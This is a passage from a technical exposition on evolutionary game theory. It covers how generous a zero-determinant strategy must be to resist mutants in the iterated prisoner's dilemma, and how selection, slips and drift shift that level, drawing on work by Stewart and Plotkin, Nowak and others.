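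Neither d nor e can be negative. If the mutant earned more than R against a resident, the relation means the resident would also earn more than R, but two players can't both average more than R when 2R > T + S. The same limit applies to two mutants playing each other.

The weak-selection condition for robustness compares two weighted sums. On the mutants' side, their payoff from each other counts N − 2 times and their payoff against a resident 2N − 1 times. On the residents' side, their payoff against a mutant counts N + 1 times and their payoff from each other 2(N − 2) times. The resident strategy is robust if the mutants' side is no larger. After substituting the four payoffs, each side contains R exactly 3(N − 1) times. These terms cancel and leave

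(N + 1)d/s ≤ (2N − 1)d + (N − 2)e.

The left side is the damage that mutants do to residents, and the right side is what the mutants themselves lose. A positive e only makes the inequality easier to satisfy, so the hardest case is e = 0, when mutants cooperate fully with each other. Dividing by d then gives the bound on s. If d is also zero, as for AllC, both sides are zero and the mutant takes over with probability exactly 1/N. Players who cooperate just as fully can therefore still replace a robust generous strategy by chance.

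| Population N | Slope needed to prevent replacement | Slope needed to stop a lone mutant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 0.50 | close to 0 |

The last column comes from a simpler comparison. A lone mutant loses d in every game it plays, while each resident loses d/s in only one game out of N − 1. The mutant therefore does worse than the residents when s > 1/(N − 1), which is true of almost any generous strategy in a large population. Extortioners instead need a slope below 1/(N − 1).

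Preventing replacement is the stricter requirement in every population of more than two individuals. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues proposed in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004) that a strategy should count as stable in a finite population only if selection opposes both the first mutant's spread and its eventual takeover. Generous strategies above the bound meet both requirements against any mutant that does not fully cooperate with them.

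Some authors measure generosity by 1/s, which turns the bound into an upper limit of (2N − 1)/(N + 1). The 2013 preprint of the theorem, *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies*, has a sign error in the denominator, giving N − 1 instead of N + 1. For three players, this error lowers the minimum robust slope from 0.8 to 0.4. The difference is negligible in large populations.

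### The most dangerous mutant

A mutant can't exceed this bound by having a longer memory, because neither the linear relation nor the ceiling of R depends on how much the mutant remembers. Memory does help a mutant reach the worst case, in which it cooperates with its own kind and exploits everyone else. For example, a mutant could defect in the first round, then cooperate forever if the other player also defected in that round and defect forever otherwise. Two such mutants lose something only in the first round, so in the long run e = 0. Generous residents open by cooperating, so the mutant always defects against them, as AllD would. The opening defection is a handshake of the kind that evolved in the simulations by Knight and colleagues, used here to exploit the residents.

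AllD is much less dangerous than mutants that recognise each other, because two defectors earn nothing from each other. In a large population playing the example game, a generous strategy with a slope of 1/9 or more is robust against AllD, but it needs a slope of 1/2 to be robust against those mutants as well. An extortioner needs a slope of 1/9 or less to be robust against AllC.

The theorem concerns a population that is already generous and faces one kind of mutant at a time, so robustness also doesn't mean earning the most against a mix of opponents. Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, found that strategies with longer memories can outperform memory-one strategies when there are several different opponents.

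### Where the one half comes from

In a large population, let x be the share of mutants that cooperate fully with each other. A mutant loses d whenever it meets a resident, which costs it (1 − x)d on average. A resident loses d/s whenever it meets a mutant, or xd/s on average. The mutants are ahead once

x > s/(1 + s).

The size of d does not affect this tipping point. At a slope of 0.9, the mutants must reach 47 per cent of the population before they do better than the residents. That threshold falls to a third at a slope of 0.5 and to 9 per cent at 0.1.

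Selection works against the mutants below the tipping point and for them above it, so whether it favours their takeover overall depends on how much weight each stage has. Under weak selection, the stage with i mutants has weight N − i. In a large population, this weight is proportional to 1 − x, where x is the mutants' share of the population, and the weighted average of x is 1/3. The mutants' lead is linear in x, so its weighted average equals its value at x = 1/3. Selection therefore opposes their takeover if they are still behind when they make up a third of the population.

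Nowak and colleagues called this the one-third law. If s/(1 + s) must be at least 1/3, then s must be at least 1/2, which is the limit of the theorem. They had derived the law to show how a single tit-for-tat player could take over a population of defectors. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, weak selection favours that takeover in a large population if games last more than three rounds on average. In a population of three, games must average more than 10.5 rounds.

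Their model differs from the imitation process used here. In each step one individual reproduces, with higher-payoff individuals more likely to be chosen, and the offspring replaces a random member of the population. This difference has little effect on the law, since *Universality of weak selection* (2010) reports that it holds for a large class of evolutionary processes. The assumption of a constant population size matters more. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) reports simulations in which the law could break down in growing populations, and mutants with a tipping point above one third could still do better than neutral ones. The value of 1/2 may therefore not apply to a growing population.

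### How much forgiveness this allows

The slope determines how often a generous player cooperates with someone who always defects. In the donation game, this frequency is q, the reactive player's probability of forgiving a defection. At s = 1/2, q equals (b − c)/(2b + c), which is 2/7 in the example game. Classical generous tit-for-tat forgives more than twice as often, with probability 1 − c/b, or 2/3. The limit is lower in smaller populations, at 4/17 for ten players and 2/19 for three.

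A player can also stay on the same line while reacting more slowly. With s = 1/2 and a convergence factor of φ = 1/7, half the largest possible value, a generous player in the example game cooperates 64 per cent of the time after being exploited but only 14 per cent of the time after mutual defection. Against a constant defector, it still cooperates in 2/7 of the rounds. Changing φ therefore affects when the generous player forgives a defector, but not the total payoff it loses by forgiving.

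The limit of 2/7 applies beyond zero-determinant strategies, to any population whose members cooperate fully with each other and cooperate with a constant defector in a share f of rounds. A mutant with a handshake gains 3f from each resident, and the resident loses f. When mutants make up a third of a large population, they average (2 + 6f)/3 and the residents average (4 − f)/3, so the mutants are ahead if f is above 2/7.

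Generous tit-for-tat fails by a wide margin. Its slope is 0, so a defector earns 2 from it, the same as a resident earns from another resident, and the residents bear all of the loss from defection. Even AllD, which has no handshake, therefore earns more than the residents at every stage. In a population of 100 at selection strength 1, a single AllD mutant takes over from generous tit-for-tat 7.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral mutant.

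### Good strategies and win-stay lose-shift

Many strategies outside the zero-determinant class also sustain cooperation. In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2012) looked for all the memory-one strategies that do so between two players who each try to maximize their own payoff. He calls a strategy good if it always cooperates after mutual cooperation and the co-player can earn R or more only when both earn exactly R. Any lasting departure from mutual cooperation therefore leaves the co-player with less than R.

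For a strategy that always cooperates after mutual cooperation, Akin proved that two inequalities decide the matter. In the donation game they are

(c/b) × p_T < 1 − p_S

(c/(b − c)) × p_P < 1 − p_S.

The second inequality ensures that AllD earns less than R. The first ensures the same for a co-player who defects only after mutual cooperation and so never gets stuck in mutual defection. If a strategy violates either inequality, one of these two co-players can earn at least R while the strategy itself earns less than R.

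Generous strategies with a positive slope pass both tests. For generous tit-for-tat, both inequalities become equalities, so it narrowly fails to be good, and an opponent can reduce its payoff without lowering their own. Win-stay lose-shift always passes the first test because p_T is 0. It passes the second when b is more than twice c, as in the example game. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it narrowly fails because a constant defector alternately earns 5 and 1 against it, an average of exactly R.

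Stewart and Plotkin describe all these strategies with one extra parameter, λ, which lowers both p_S and p_T by φλ. The relation between the payoffs becomes

co-player's payoff − R = s × (own payoff − R) − λ × (share of rounds in which only one player cooperates).

Zero-determinant strategies have λ = 0. If λ is positive, the co-player loses an extra amount for every round in which the moves differ, whichever player defected. The payoffs then no longer lie on a single line, because the total extra loss depends on how the co-player plays.

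In a large population, a good strategy with slope s is robust if λ is above both (b + c)(1 − 2s) and (b − c)(1 − 2s)/3. With λ = 0 this gives s > 1/2 again. A positive λ can make up for a lower slope, but in the example game λ cannot exceed 3 + s without making p_T negative, so no strategy with a slope of 1/9 or less can be robust. A strategy with a slope of 0.2 and λ = 2.4 is on the boundary. It never cooperates straight after being exploited, but cooperates 20 per cent of the time after exploiting its opponent and 40 per cent after mutual defection. Against a constant defector it cooperates in 2/7 of rounds.

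In the example game, win-stay lose-shift has s = −1/3 and λ = 8/3, but at that slope it would need λ above 20/3 to be robust. It cooperates with a constant defector in every second round, well above the limit of 2/7. Ordinary defectors gain little from this because they earn nothing among themselves. They overtake win-stay lose-shift only once they make up half the population, whereas defectors with a handshake overtake it at one sixth.

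This weakness is easy to miss in a random search. In the preprint, Stewart and Plotkin tested win-stay lose-shift against ten million random memory-one mutants in a population of 100 at selection strength σ = 1. None replaced it with a probability above 1/N, and they concluded that no strategy was favoured to do so. The published paper reverses this conclusion, identifying a strategy that selection does favour. The handshake mutant replaces win-stay lose-shift 1.8 per cent of the time at σ = 0.1, but only 0.13 per cent at σ = 1.

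### What happens when selection is strong

The theorem assumes weak selection, but in the imitation process its conclusion holds at any selection strength. The terms E₁ to E_{N−1} in the full takeover formula depend exponentially on running totals of the mutants' leads, and under the weak-selection condition these totals average zero or less. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so the E's average at least 1 and the takeover probability is at most 1/N. Nowak and colleagues rely on the same one-way property in their model.

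A strategy that fails the weak-selection test against some mutant may still resist that mutant when selection is strong. One example is a generous resident with a slope of 0.3 in a population of 100, facing the handshake mutant that always defects against residents. At σ = 0.1 the mutant's chance of taking over is 1.1 per cent, slightly higher than a neutral mutant's. At σ = 1 it is about 0.002 per cent, because the mutants will very likely die out before they reach the tipping point. According to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), under strong selection the test for a finite population becomes the same as the test for an infinite one, which requires only that rare mutants do worse than residents.

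The theorem's bound on generosity remains exact under strong selection if every mutant is possible, because some mutants defect against residents only occasionally. Such a mutant loses little at the start, so selection against it is weak even when σ is large. The most successful mutant of this kind replaces the residents 1.3 per cent of the time when their slope is 0.3, and 3.4 per cent of the time when it is 0.1. However, a resident that falls slightly short of the bound is only slightly more vulnerable than one that meets it.

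Strong selection makes it harder for generous mutants to replace defectors. When σ is very small, a generous mutant among 99 defectors in the example game does better on average than a neutral one if its slope is above about 0.35. At σ = 1, it needs a slope of about 0.61 because its early losses matter more.

| Slope | Cooperates with a defector | Chance of replacing AllD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% of rounds | 7.1% |
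| 0.67 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 58% | below 0.001% |

A strategy can thus be generous enough to remain dominant once it is established, but too generous to take over a population of defectors. A slope near 1 is safer for both.

### Evolution among all memory-one strategies

Stewart and Plotkin tested whether evolution finds robust generous strategies by repeating the simulations with random memory-one mutants that Hilbe and colleagues had used to study extortion. The game again had b = 3 and c = 1, but each run continued until ten million mutants had taken over, and a strategy counted as near a set if it was within a distance of 0.05.

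Except when very small, populations spent more than 100 times longer near robust generous zero-determinant strategies than expected by chance. Selection also favoured good strategies in general, but it worked against extortioners and against zero-determinant strategies as a whole, which agrees with the earlier results. Robust generous strategies are a small part of the zero-determinant class, so their success did not show in averages over it.

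In a large population, the region within 0.05 of these strategies fills only about a thousandth of the strategy space. A hundredfold excess over chance therefore means that the population spends roughly a tenth of its time in that region and the rest at other strategies.

These simulations were outside the weak-selection regime, with Nσ = 100, or σ = 1 in a population of 100. In the preprint, which used σ = 100 and pooled generous strategies of every level, the excess was only about fivefold, and the average strategy was a mixture of generosity and win-stay lose-shift. Since both the selection strength and the set of strategies changed between the two versions, the figures don't show how much each contributed to the difference. In the published analysis of individual good strategies under weak and strong selection, almost all the most favoured ones were generous. The exceptions were close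 to win-stay lose-shift, which selection also strongly favoured even though it isn't robust.

Chen and colleagues compared two levels of generosity using the replacement test they had applied to extortioners. In a two-player game with the same ratio of benefit to cost, they tested slopes of about 0.91 and 0.2, one on each side of the theorem's bound. The less generous residents withstood more random mutants at every population size, and the less generous mutants also took over more often. This supports limited generosity, but the two slopes are too far apart to show whether anything special happens near 1/2.

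All these tests draw mutants uniformly from the space of strategies. If new strategies tend to resemble existing ones, some of the mutants most able to invade may never arise, or may arise far more often. The theorem's comparison of a resident with a single mutant doesn't depend on how mutants are drawn, but the time a population spends near each strategy does.

### Contests with the classic strategies

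Stewart and Plotkin also tested a generous strategy with a slope of 2/3 against familiar rules such as AllD, AllC, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. They used the set-up Hilbe and colleagues had used for extortioners, again with either very rare mutations or a mutation rate of 5 per cent, but with populations of up to 1,000.

In very small populations, defectors and extortioners were the most common. As the population grew, the generous strategy and win-stay lose-shift took over most of it. Against AllD alone, the generous strategy won except in very small populations, while win-stay lose-shift lost. They differ because a generous mutant has a 1.7 per cent chance of replacing AllD in a population of 100, while win-stay lose-shift has almost no chance of doing so directly.

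Win-stay lose-shift has its own advantage when the competitors include AllC, the unconditional cooperator. After a single mistake, it exploits AllC by defecting until another mistake occurs. On average it earns 2.5 against AllC, which earns 0.5. Generous players earn 2 against AllC, the same as they earn from each other, and cannot stop cooperators from drifting in. In the contests with several strategies, win-stay lose-shift was therefore slightly ahead of the generous strategy when AllC was present and slightly behind it when AllC was absent.

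Frequent mutation helps the generous strategy. At a mutation rate of 5 per cent, defectors keep appearing and residents always lose something to them. Win-stay lose-shift loses 0.5 per round to a defector, but the generous strategy loses only 0.18. Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies can outperform even win-stay lose-shift under these conditions, which they attribute to generous players eliminating AllD and tit-for-tat efficiently. The robustness theorem doesn't cover this case, because several kinds of mutant are present at once.

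In a separate test, they introduced each strategy as a mutant into populations of 100 playing random memory-one strategies. A generous strategy with a slope of 0.99 did better than a neutral mutant in about 96 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for win-stay lose-shift. When win-stay lose-shift succeeded, it often did so with very high probability, but its failures were also more severe. The generous strategy's results varied less because its slope limits how far it can fall behind any opponent. This gap in payoffs is always 1 − s times the generous player's shortfall from R, or a hundredth of the shortfall at a slope of 0.99.

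The analysis so far assumes that the payoffs are fixed. *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014) reports later work in which Stewart and Plotkin made the game more flexible and found that selfish strategies could then be more successful. A slope that protects cooperation in one game may not protect it if the game changes along with the players.

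## What changes when zero-determinant strategies compete only with one another

The argument for limited generosity depended on mutants that can use any strategy, especially those that defect against residents and cooperate with each other. A zero-determinant mutant has less freedom, because its strategy also enforces a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. When it meets a zero-determinant resident, the baselines and slopes of the two strategies determine both payoffs.

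### Payoffs where two lines cross

Suppose residents have baseline l and slope s, while a mutant has baseline l′ and slope s′. The resident's strategy enforces

mutant's payoff − l = s × (resident's payoff − l),

and the mutant's strategy enforces

resident's payoff − l′ = s′ × (mutant's payoff − l′).

Solving the two equations gives

mutant's payoff = [(1 − s)l + s(1 − s′)l′]/(1 − ss′)

resident's payoff = [(1 − s′)l′ + s′(1 − s)l]/(1 − ss′).

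The solution fails only when ss′ = 1, for example when two tit-for-tat players meet and their lines coincide. For slopes between 0 and 1, each player's payoff is a weighted average of the two baselines. If the slopes are equal, the weights are 1/(1 + s) on the other player's baseline and s/(1 + s) on the player's own, so the player with the lower baseline earns more.

If the baselines are equal, both payoffs equal l, whatever the slopes. A mutant that differs from the residents only in its slope takes over with probability exactly 1/N, however strong selection is. Among zero-determinant strategies, selection acts on the baseline, and the level of extortion or generosity matters only by affecting how it does so.

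### Why the baseline rises

Adaptive dynamics is a method for describing a large population that evolves by small mutations. All members have almost the same strategy, and the population moves in the direction that most increases a lone mutant's payoff against the residents. Differentiating the mutant's payoff with respect to l′ and s′, and then setting both equal to the residents' values, gives

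rate of change of the slope = 0

rate of change of the baseline = s/(1 + s) = 1/(1 + χ).

This is the two-player case of equations that Chen, Wu and Wang derived for groups. The rate is positive for every positive slope. A mutant that raises its baseline slightly cooperates more, and the residents it meets respond by cooperating more. The resident in each match gains χ times as much as the mutant, but in a large population hardly any residents meet the mutant, so the mutant earns more than the average resident.

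The table compares three levels in the example game, where χ means 1/s at every baseline. The last two columns give the chance that a single mutant takes over a population of 100 at selection strength 1, if it has the same slope and a baseline 0.1 higher or lower. A neutral mutant's chance is 1 per cent.

| χ | Rate of rise | Time from baseline 0 to 2 | Higher baseline takes over | Lower baseline takes over |
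|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 4.2 | 4.6% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 6 | 3.3% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 22 | 1.5% | 0.65% |

Stronger extortion slows the move from extortion to generosity but does not stop it. The move takes about five times as long at χ = 10 as at χ = 1.1; the unit of time is arbitrary, but the ratio is meaningful. Because the slope stays constant during the move, players who start out more extortionate end up more generous. A population that starts at χ = 10 ends with a slope of 0.1, well below the 1/2 it would need to resist every possible mutant.

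A negative slope reverses the direction in which the baseline evolves. AllC has a slope of −1/3 in the example game, so its baseline should fall at rate 1/2. A direct calculation gives the same rate. A mutant that cooperates unconditionally but 1 per cent less often has a baseline 0.02 lower and saves 0.01 in costs, and the residents treat it as before because they ignore what it does.

### Small populations can move the other way

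In a small population, the residents' gains from meeting the mutant are no longer negligible. Stewart and Plotkin inserted the payoffs above into the weak-selection condition for replacement. Selection favours the replacement of residents by a zero-determinant mutant if

(l′ − l) × [2(1 − s′)((N − 1)s − 1) + (1 − s)((N − 1)s′ − 1)] > 0.

The outcome depends on how each slope compares with 1/(N − 1). Selection favours the higher baseline when both slopes are above that value and the lower baseline when both are below it. If the strategies have the same slope s, the higher baseline therefore wins when s > 1/(N − 1). The same threshold determines, for the same reason, whether a lone mutant falls behind extortioners or generous players.

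With equal slopes, the result doesn't depend on weak selection. The mutants' lead in average payoff is then

(l′ − l) × ((N − 1)s − 1)/((N − 1)(1 + s))

at every stage, from the first mutant to the last resident. A mutant that can invade can therefore also take over, and the reverse. At χ = 10 the lead is 0.082 times the difference in baselines in a population of 100, and −0.010 times that difference in a population of ten. Selection thus lowers the baseline in the smaller population, though only weakly. In a population of two, the threshold is 1 and the baseline falls at every slope below it, because the player who wins the match also wins the evolutionary contest.

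Mutants with a different slope can still replace severe extortioners in small populations. In a population of ten, extortioners with χ = 10 resist a generous mutant with the same slope, but selection favours their replacement by any generous mutant with a slope above 0.13. Stewart and Plotkin proved more generally that in any population of size N > 2, generous mutants with a slope above (N + 1)/(2N − 1) can displace every zero-determinant strategy whose baseline is below R.

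### When the slopes differ

In a large population where mutants make up a share x, their lead in average payoff is

(l′ − l)/(1 − ss′) × [x·s′(1 − s) + (1 − x)·s(1 − s′)].

If both slopes are positive, the bracket is positive at every x, and the strategy with the higher baseline wins from any starting share. If one slope is negative, the bracket changes sign at some share of mutants. That share depends on the two slopes but not on the baselines, which affect only the size and direction of the lead.

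In the donation game, the formula also covers AllC and AllD. It shows that the best level of generosity depends on the residents' strategy. The next table gives the chance that one generous mutant takes over a population of 100 at selection strength 1.

| Generous mutant's slope | Against extortioners, χ = 2 | Against extortioners, χ = 10 | Against AllD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 11% | 7.1% |
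| 0.5 | 48% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 15% | below 0.001% |

Against extortioners, the most generous mutant does best. An extortioner returns part of what it receives, so a mutant with a slope of 0.1 earns 0.95 from each extortioner with χ = 2, while a mutant with a slope of 0.9 earns 0.18. The extortioner earns twice as much as the mutant in both cases, but this matters little while mutants are rare. Against AllD, which returns nothing, each extra act of forgiveness lowers the mutant's payoff.

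Established generous players can also be more generous when they face only other zero-determinant strategies. In a large population, weak selection cannot favour replacing a generous strategy with any other zero-determinant strategy if the generous strategy's slope is at least 1/5, or 0.21 in a population of 100. The bound against all strategies is about 1/2 because some mutants exploit residents while earning R from each other. No zero-determinant mutant can do both, because it earns its own baseline against its own kind, and if that baseline is R, it also cooperates fully with generous residents. Generosity therefore needs to be limited mostly because of opponents who ignore what they receive or who do not belong to any zero-determinant class.

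Both settings also mattered when Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary behavior of generalized zero-determinant strategies in iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested zero-determinant players against AllC, AllD, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. They varied the extortion factor and moved the baseline between the extortionate and generous ends. Players in a well-mixed population or on a square lattice copied neighbours who did better. Extortion-like strategies sometimes earned more than their cooperative opponents but were still unstable. Against opponents that tended to defect, they sometimes earned less in each match yet dominated the population or coexisted with the defectors. Liu and colleagues concluded that a well-chosen level of generosity could make the strategies more successful.

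The formula for the lead explains why a strategy can win its matches without taking over the population, or lose them and still take over. In the example game, a player with χ = 2 and a baseline between 0 and 2 wins every match against AllC, but the strategy stops spreading at 20 per cent of a large population. The same player loses every match against AllD, but the strategy takes over once it exceeds 20 per cent. At χ = 10, both figures are 69 per cent. The baseline doesn't affect these figures, but it does determine how much the players earn.

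### The simulated move from extortion to generosity

Stewart and Plotkin tested the predicted rise in the baseline by simulating 1,000 separate populations, with b = 3, c = 1, N = 100 and selection strength 1. Each population began with everyone playing the same extortionate strategy, with a random slope between 0 and 1. Mutations were rare. A mutant's baseline was usually close to the residents', but its slope and convergence factor could take any feasible value. The average baseline rose from the extortionate end to the generous end.

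This is what the inequality predicts, since only about 1 per cent of the starting slopes lay below the threshold of 1/99. Unlike adaptive dynamics, however, the simulation lets a mutation change the slope by any feasible amount. Populations that started with negative slopes also became generous. Under adaptive dynamics their slope would have stayed negative and their baseline would have fallen, but in the simulation a mutant with a positive slope could reverse the decline. The published curve shows the average baseline and not the slope, so it doesn't show which level of generosity the populations reached.

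### When mutations change the probabilities themselves

Mutations can change the slope as well as the baseline. Chen, Wang and Fu applied adaptive dynamics to the probabilities p_R, p_S and p_T, which determine p_P because the strategy must remain zero-determinant. The population stops evolving wherever it reaches an equalizer, but only part of the equalizer surface is stable. A population that strays slightly from the surface returns to it if p_R + p_S + p_T is below 2 and moves further away if the sum is above 2. In the example game, the equalizer that holds the co-player's payoff at 1 has a sum of 5/3 and is stable, while generous tit-for-tat has a sum of 8/3 and lies on the unstable part.

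A population can reach the surface only if its slope falls to 0. This is consistent with the finding that the slope is neutral, since both results follow from the same payoffs. A small change in the probabilities may alter the baseline, the slope and the convergence factor, but only the change in baseline affects a rare mutant's payoff. Chen, Wang and Fu calculated that the probabilities evolve in the direction that raises the baseline fastest, with the change multiplied by s/(1 + s). Moving in that direction usually changes the slope as well, even though selection doesn't favour that change, much as the steepest path up a hill may also lead east or west. Once the slope reaches 0, the multiplier is 0 too and the baseline stops rising.

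This side effect can trap severe extortioners. In the donation game, the equations of Chen, Wang and Fu imply that an extortionate population reaches full cooperation if χ starts below 2. If χ starts above 2, the slope reaches 0 too early, and the population stops at an equalizer with an intermediate baseline. The dividing line is the same for every b and c. In the example game, the outcomes are:

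| Starting χ | Final baseline | Final slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0 |

The first row assumes that the extortioner starts with the largest possible convergence factor and that a probability that reaches 1 stays there. The other rows hold for any convergence factor.

Whether severe extortion only delays generosity or blocks it thus depends on what a small mutation changes. If players inherit a baseline and a slope, even severe extortioners become fully generous in a large population. If they inherit probabilities of cooperating, severe extortioners move only part of the way toward full generosity. The second assumption is closer to how memory-one strategies are usually modelled, but it fits poorly with the restriction to zero-determinant strategies, since most such mutations produce strategies outside that family. Larger mutations,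 like those in Stewart and Plotkin's simulation, would also let a population escape from an equalizer.

In *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) dropped the restriction and let all four probabilities change independently. Equalizers are the only rest points at which every probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The researchers followed populations from 6,561 evenly spaced starting strategies in a game where cooperation costs a tenth of the benefit. About 28 per cent reached full cooperation, 21 per cent full defection and 6 per cent an equalizer. The rest stopped at other points where at least one probability was 0 or 1.

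The choice of coordinates mattered in this larger space too. For strategies that respond only to how many players cooperated, p_S and p_T are equal, and one can treat them as a single coordinate or as two. LaPorte and colleagues found that this choice changes one component of the motion by a factor of two, which alters where some populations end up. At full cooperation, where p_R = 1, nobody defects, so small changes to the other three probabilities leave a mutant's payoff unchanged. Selection on small mutations therefore does not act on how players respond to a defection.

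## How mistakes and random drift shift the best level of generosity

Once players make mistakes, a slope just below 1 no longer looks like the safest form of generosity. It gives defectors almost nothing, but a player who uses it rarely forgives a partner's accidental defection, so two such players can spend long stretches punishing each other.

### What a slip costs

Suppose every intended move comes out reversed with probability ε. A generous reactive player then cooperates after a cooperation with probability 1 − ε, and after a defection with probability

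q′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If two copies of the strategy each cooperate in a share x of rounds, x must satisfy x = (1 − ε)x + q′(1 − x). This gives

x = q′/(ε + q′).

The cooperation rate depends only on the ratio of forgiveness (q′) to error (ε). The players cooperate 91 per cent of the time when q′ is ten times ε, and 97 per cent when it is thirty times ε. For tit-for-tat, q′ equals ε, so the rate is 50 per cent however rare errors are.

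The next table uses the example game with ε = 0.01. The slopes are those the players would enforce if they never slipped. AllD players slip too.

| Slope s | Two copies cooperate | Each copy earns | AllD earns against it | It earns against AllD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 1.72 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.7 | 94% | 1.89 | 0.52 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 1.93 | 0.88 | −0.27 |
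| 0 | 98.5% | 1.97 | 1.99 | −0.64 |

A small amount of generosity brings most of the benefit. Lowering the slope from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.72 to what two copies of the strategy earn and only 0.15 to what a defector earns. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds only 0.04 to what the two copies earn but 1.11 to what the defector earns. At a slope of 0, the defector earns slightly more than the residents do.

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in 50 per cent of rounds only if slips are equally likely in both directions. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) shows that the payoff of near-tit-for-tat players against each other can be anywhere between P and R, depending on the ratio of the two error rates. If a player who means to cooperate is nine times as likely to slip as one who means to defect, two tit-for-tat players cooperate in only 10 per cent of rounds. Generous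 players are much less sensitive to this ratio, because they forgive on purpose far more often than they cooperate by accident.

Chen and colleagues found that slips do more damage when the convergence factor φ is small. For a generous player who also responds to their own last move, the q′ in the formula is the chance of cooperating after mutual defection. At a slope of 1/2, halving φ from its largest possible value lowers that chance from 29 to 15 per cent, including slips. Two copies of the strategy then cooperate 94 per cent of the time instead of 97. A generous player with a smaller φ gives a constant defector just as much but recovers less well from slips.

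### Slopes stop being neutral

With errors, generous players with different slopes are no longer neutral against each other, because the more generous ones earn more. In a population of 100 with selection strength 1 and a 1 per cent error rate, a mutant with a slope of 0.5 takes over from residents with a slope of 0.9 about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral mutant. A mutant with a slope of 0.1 takes over from residents with a slope of 0.5 only 1.6 per cent of the time. Selection for generosity is therefore strong near tit-for-tat and almost gone by the middle of the range.

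Defectors set the outer limit. A lone AllD player in a large population earns less than the residents as long as

q < 1 − c/[(1 − 2ε)b],

which is 0.66 in the example game. A mutant that recognises its own kind and exploits everyone else is more demanding. If such mutants cooperate with each other except for slips, a large generous population needs a slope of at least about 0.54 to resist them under weak selection, compared with 0.5 when nobody slips. Errors slightly tighten the limit because they lower what residents earn from one another.

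### The classical answer

The idea that noise calls for some forgiveness is much older than zero-determinant strategies. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat does drastically worse at arbitrarily low noise, and that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage without inviting exploitation. The resulting level of forgiveness, which later authors call generous tit-for-tat, is

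q = min{(2R − S − T)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Each term is the value of q above which one form of defection earns more than mutual cooperation. A constant defector earns an average of qT + (1 − q)P per round, which exceeds R once q is above the second term. A co-player who defects once and then returns to cooperation earns T in one round and an average of qR + (1 − q)S in the next. That total exceeds 2R once q is above the first term. In the donation game both terms equal 1 − c/b, or 2/3 in the example game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the terms are 1/3 and 1/2. A single defection becomes advantageous at the lower value of q, so the answer is 1/3.

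The formula assumes that games last indefinitely and that errors are too rare to affect the payoffs directly. It gives the most forgiving strategy that no single opponent can exploit, because more forgiveness always speeds recovery from errors. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves point out that Molander compared payoffs between pairs of players and did not model population dynamics.

In a 1992 computer experiment, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated the evolution of reactive strategies with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They drew 99 strategies at random and added one close to tit-for-tat, which cooperated 99 per cent of the time after the other player cooperated and 1 per cent of the time after the other player defected. Each strategy's share of the population grew in proportion to its success. At first the strategy closest to always defecting (AllD) seemed to be winning. The near-tit-for-tat strategy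 then overtook it, but after a much longer time gave way to the strategy closest to one that always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a third of defections.

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved a version of this result with only three strategies: AllD, a near-tit-for-tat strategy and a generous one. When errors are small enough, the generous strategy eliminates the other two from some range of starting points, provided its forgiveness is below a maximum level. In the donation game, a strategy that forgives more than this cannot eliminate both others, and Núñez Rodríguez and Neves conjecture that all three may then coexist.

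It is less clear how far the 1992 result generalises. In *Reactive Strategies*, Júnior, da Silva and Wardil (2014) found that generous tit-for-tat wins only if there are not too many available strategies, and that defection wins otherwise. The outcome also depended on which version of the replicator equation they used. An experiment with a hundred strategies can therefore show that generosity may win, but it's weak evidence that evolution generally ends up at 1/3.

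### Drift towards unconditional cooperation

Even without errors, AllC can drift into a generous population because it earns the same payoff as the residents. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) prove a general version of this in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, which covers games where each player's action adds a separate amount to the payoffs, as in the donation game. If a reactive strategy is an equilibrium, every opponent who uses only the actions that the strategy plays against itself earns the same payoff. Generous players always cooperate with each other, so AllC is one of these opponents.

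Population size doesn't slow the drift when mutations are rare, because a larger population produces more AllC mutants, each proportionately less likely to take over. The drift becomes dangerous in the example game when the average chance of forgiveness across the population exceeds 2/3, because a lone defector then does better than everyone else. If the generous players have a slope of 0.9, this happens once AllC's share of the population exceeds 65 per cent. The threshold falls to 53 per cent at a slope of 0.5 and 21 per cent at 0.1.

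Equalizers are the extreme case, since they resist no mutant. Classical generous tit-for-tat is an equalizer when there are no errors. In simulations for *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) found that populations spent less than 0.01 per cent of their time at equalizers.

Once AllC has taken over, a single AllD mutant replaces it 64 per cent of the time in a population of 100 at selection strength 1. Tit-for-tat, extortioners or mildly generous players can then start the return to cooperation. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* reports the same cycle in simulations of small groups, using a generous strategy with a slope of 0.8. In those simulations, adding AllC to the available strategies was enough to destabilise generosity.

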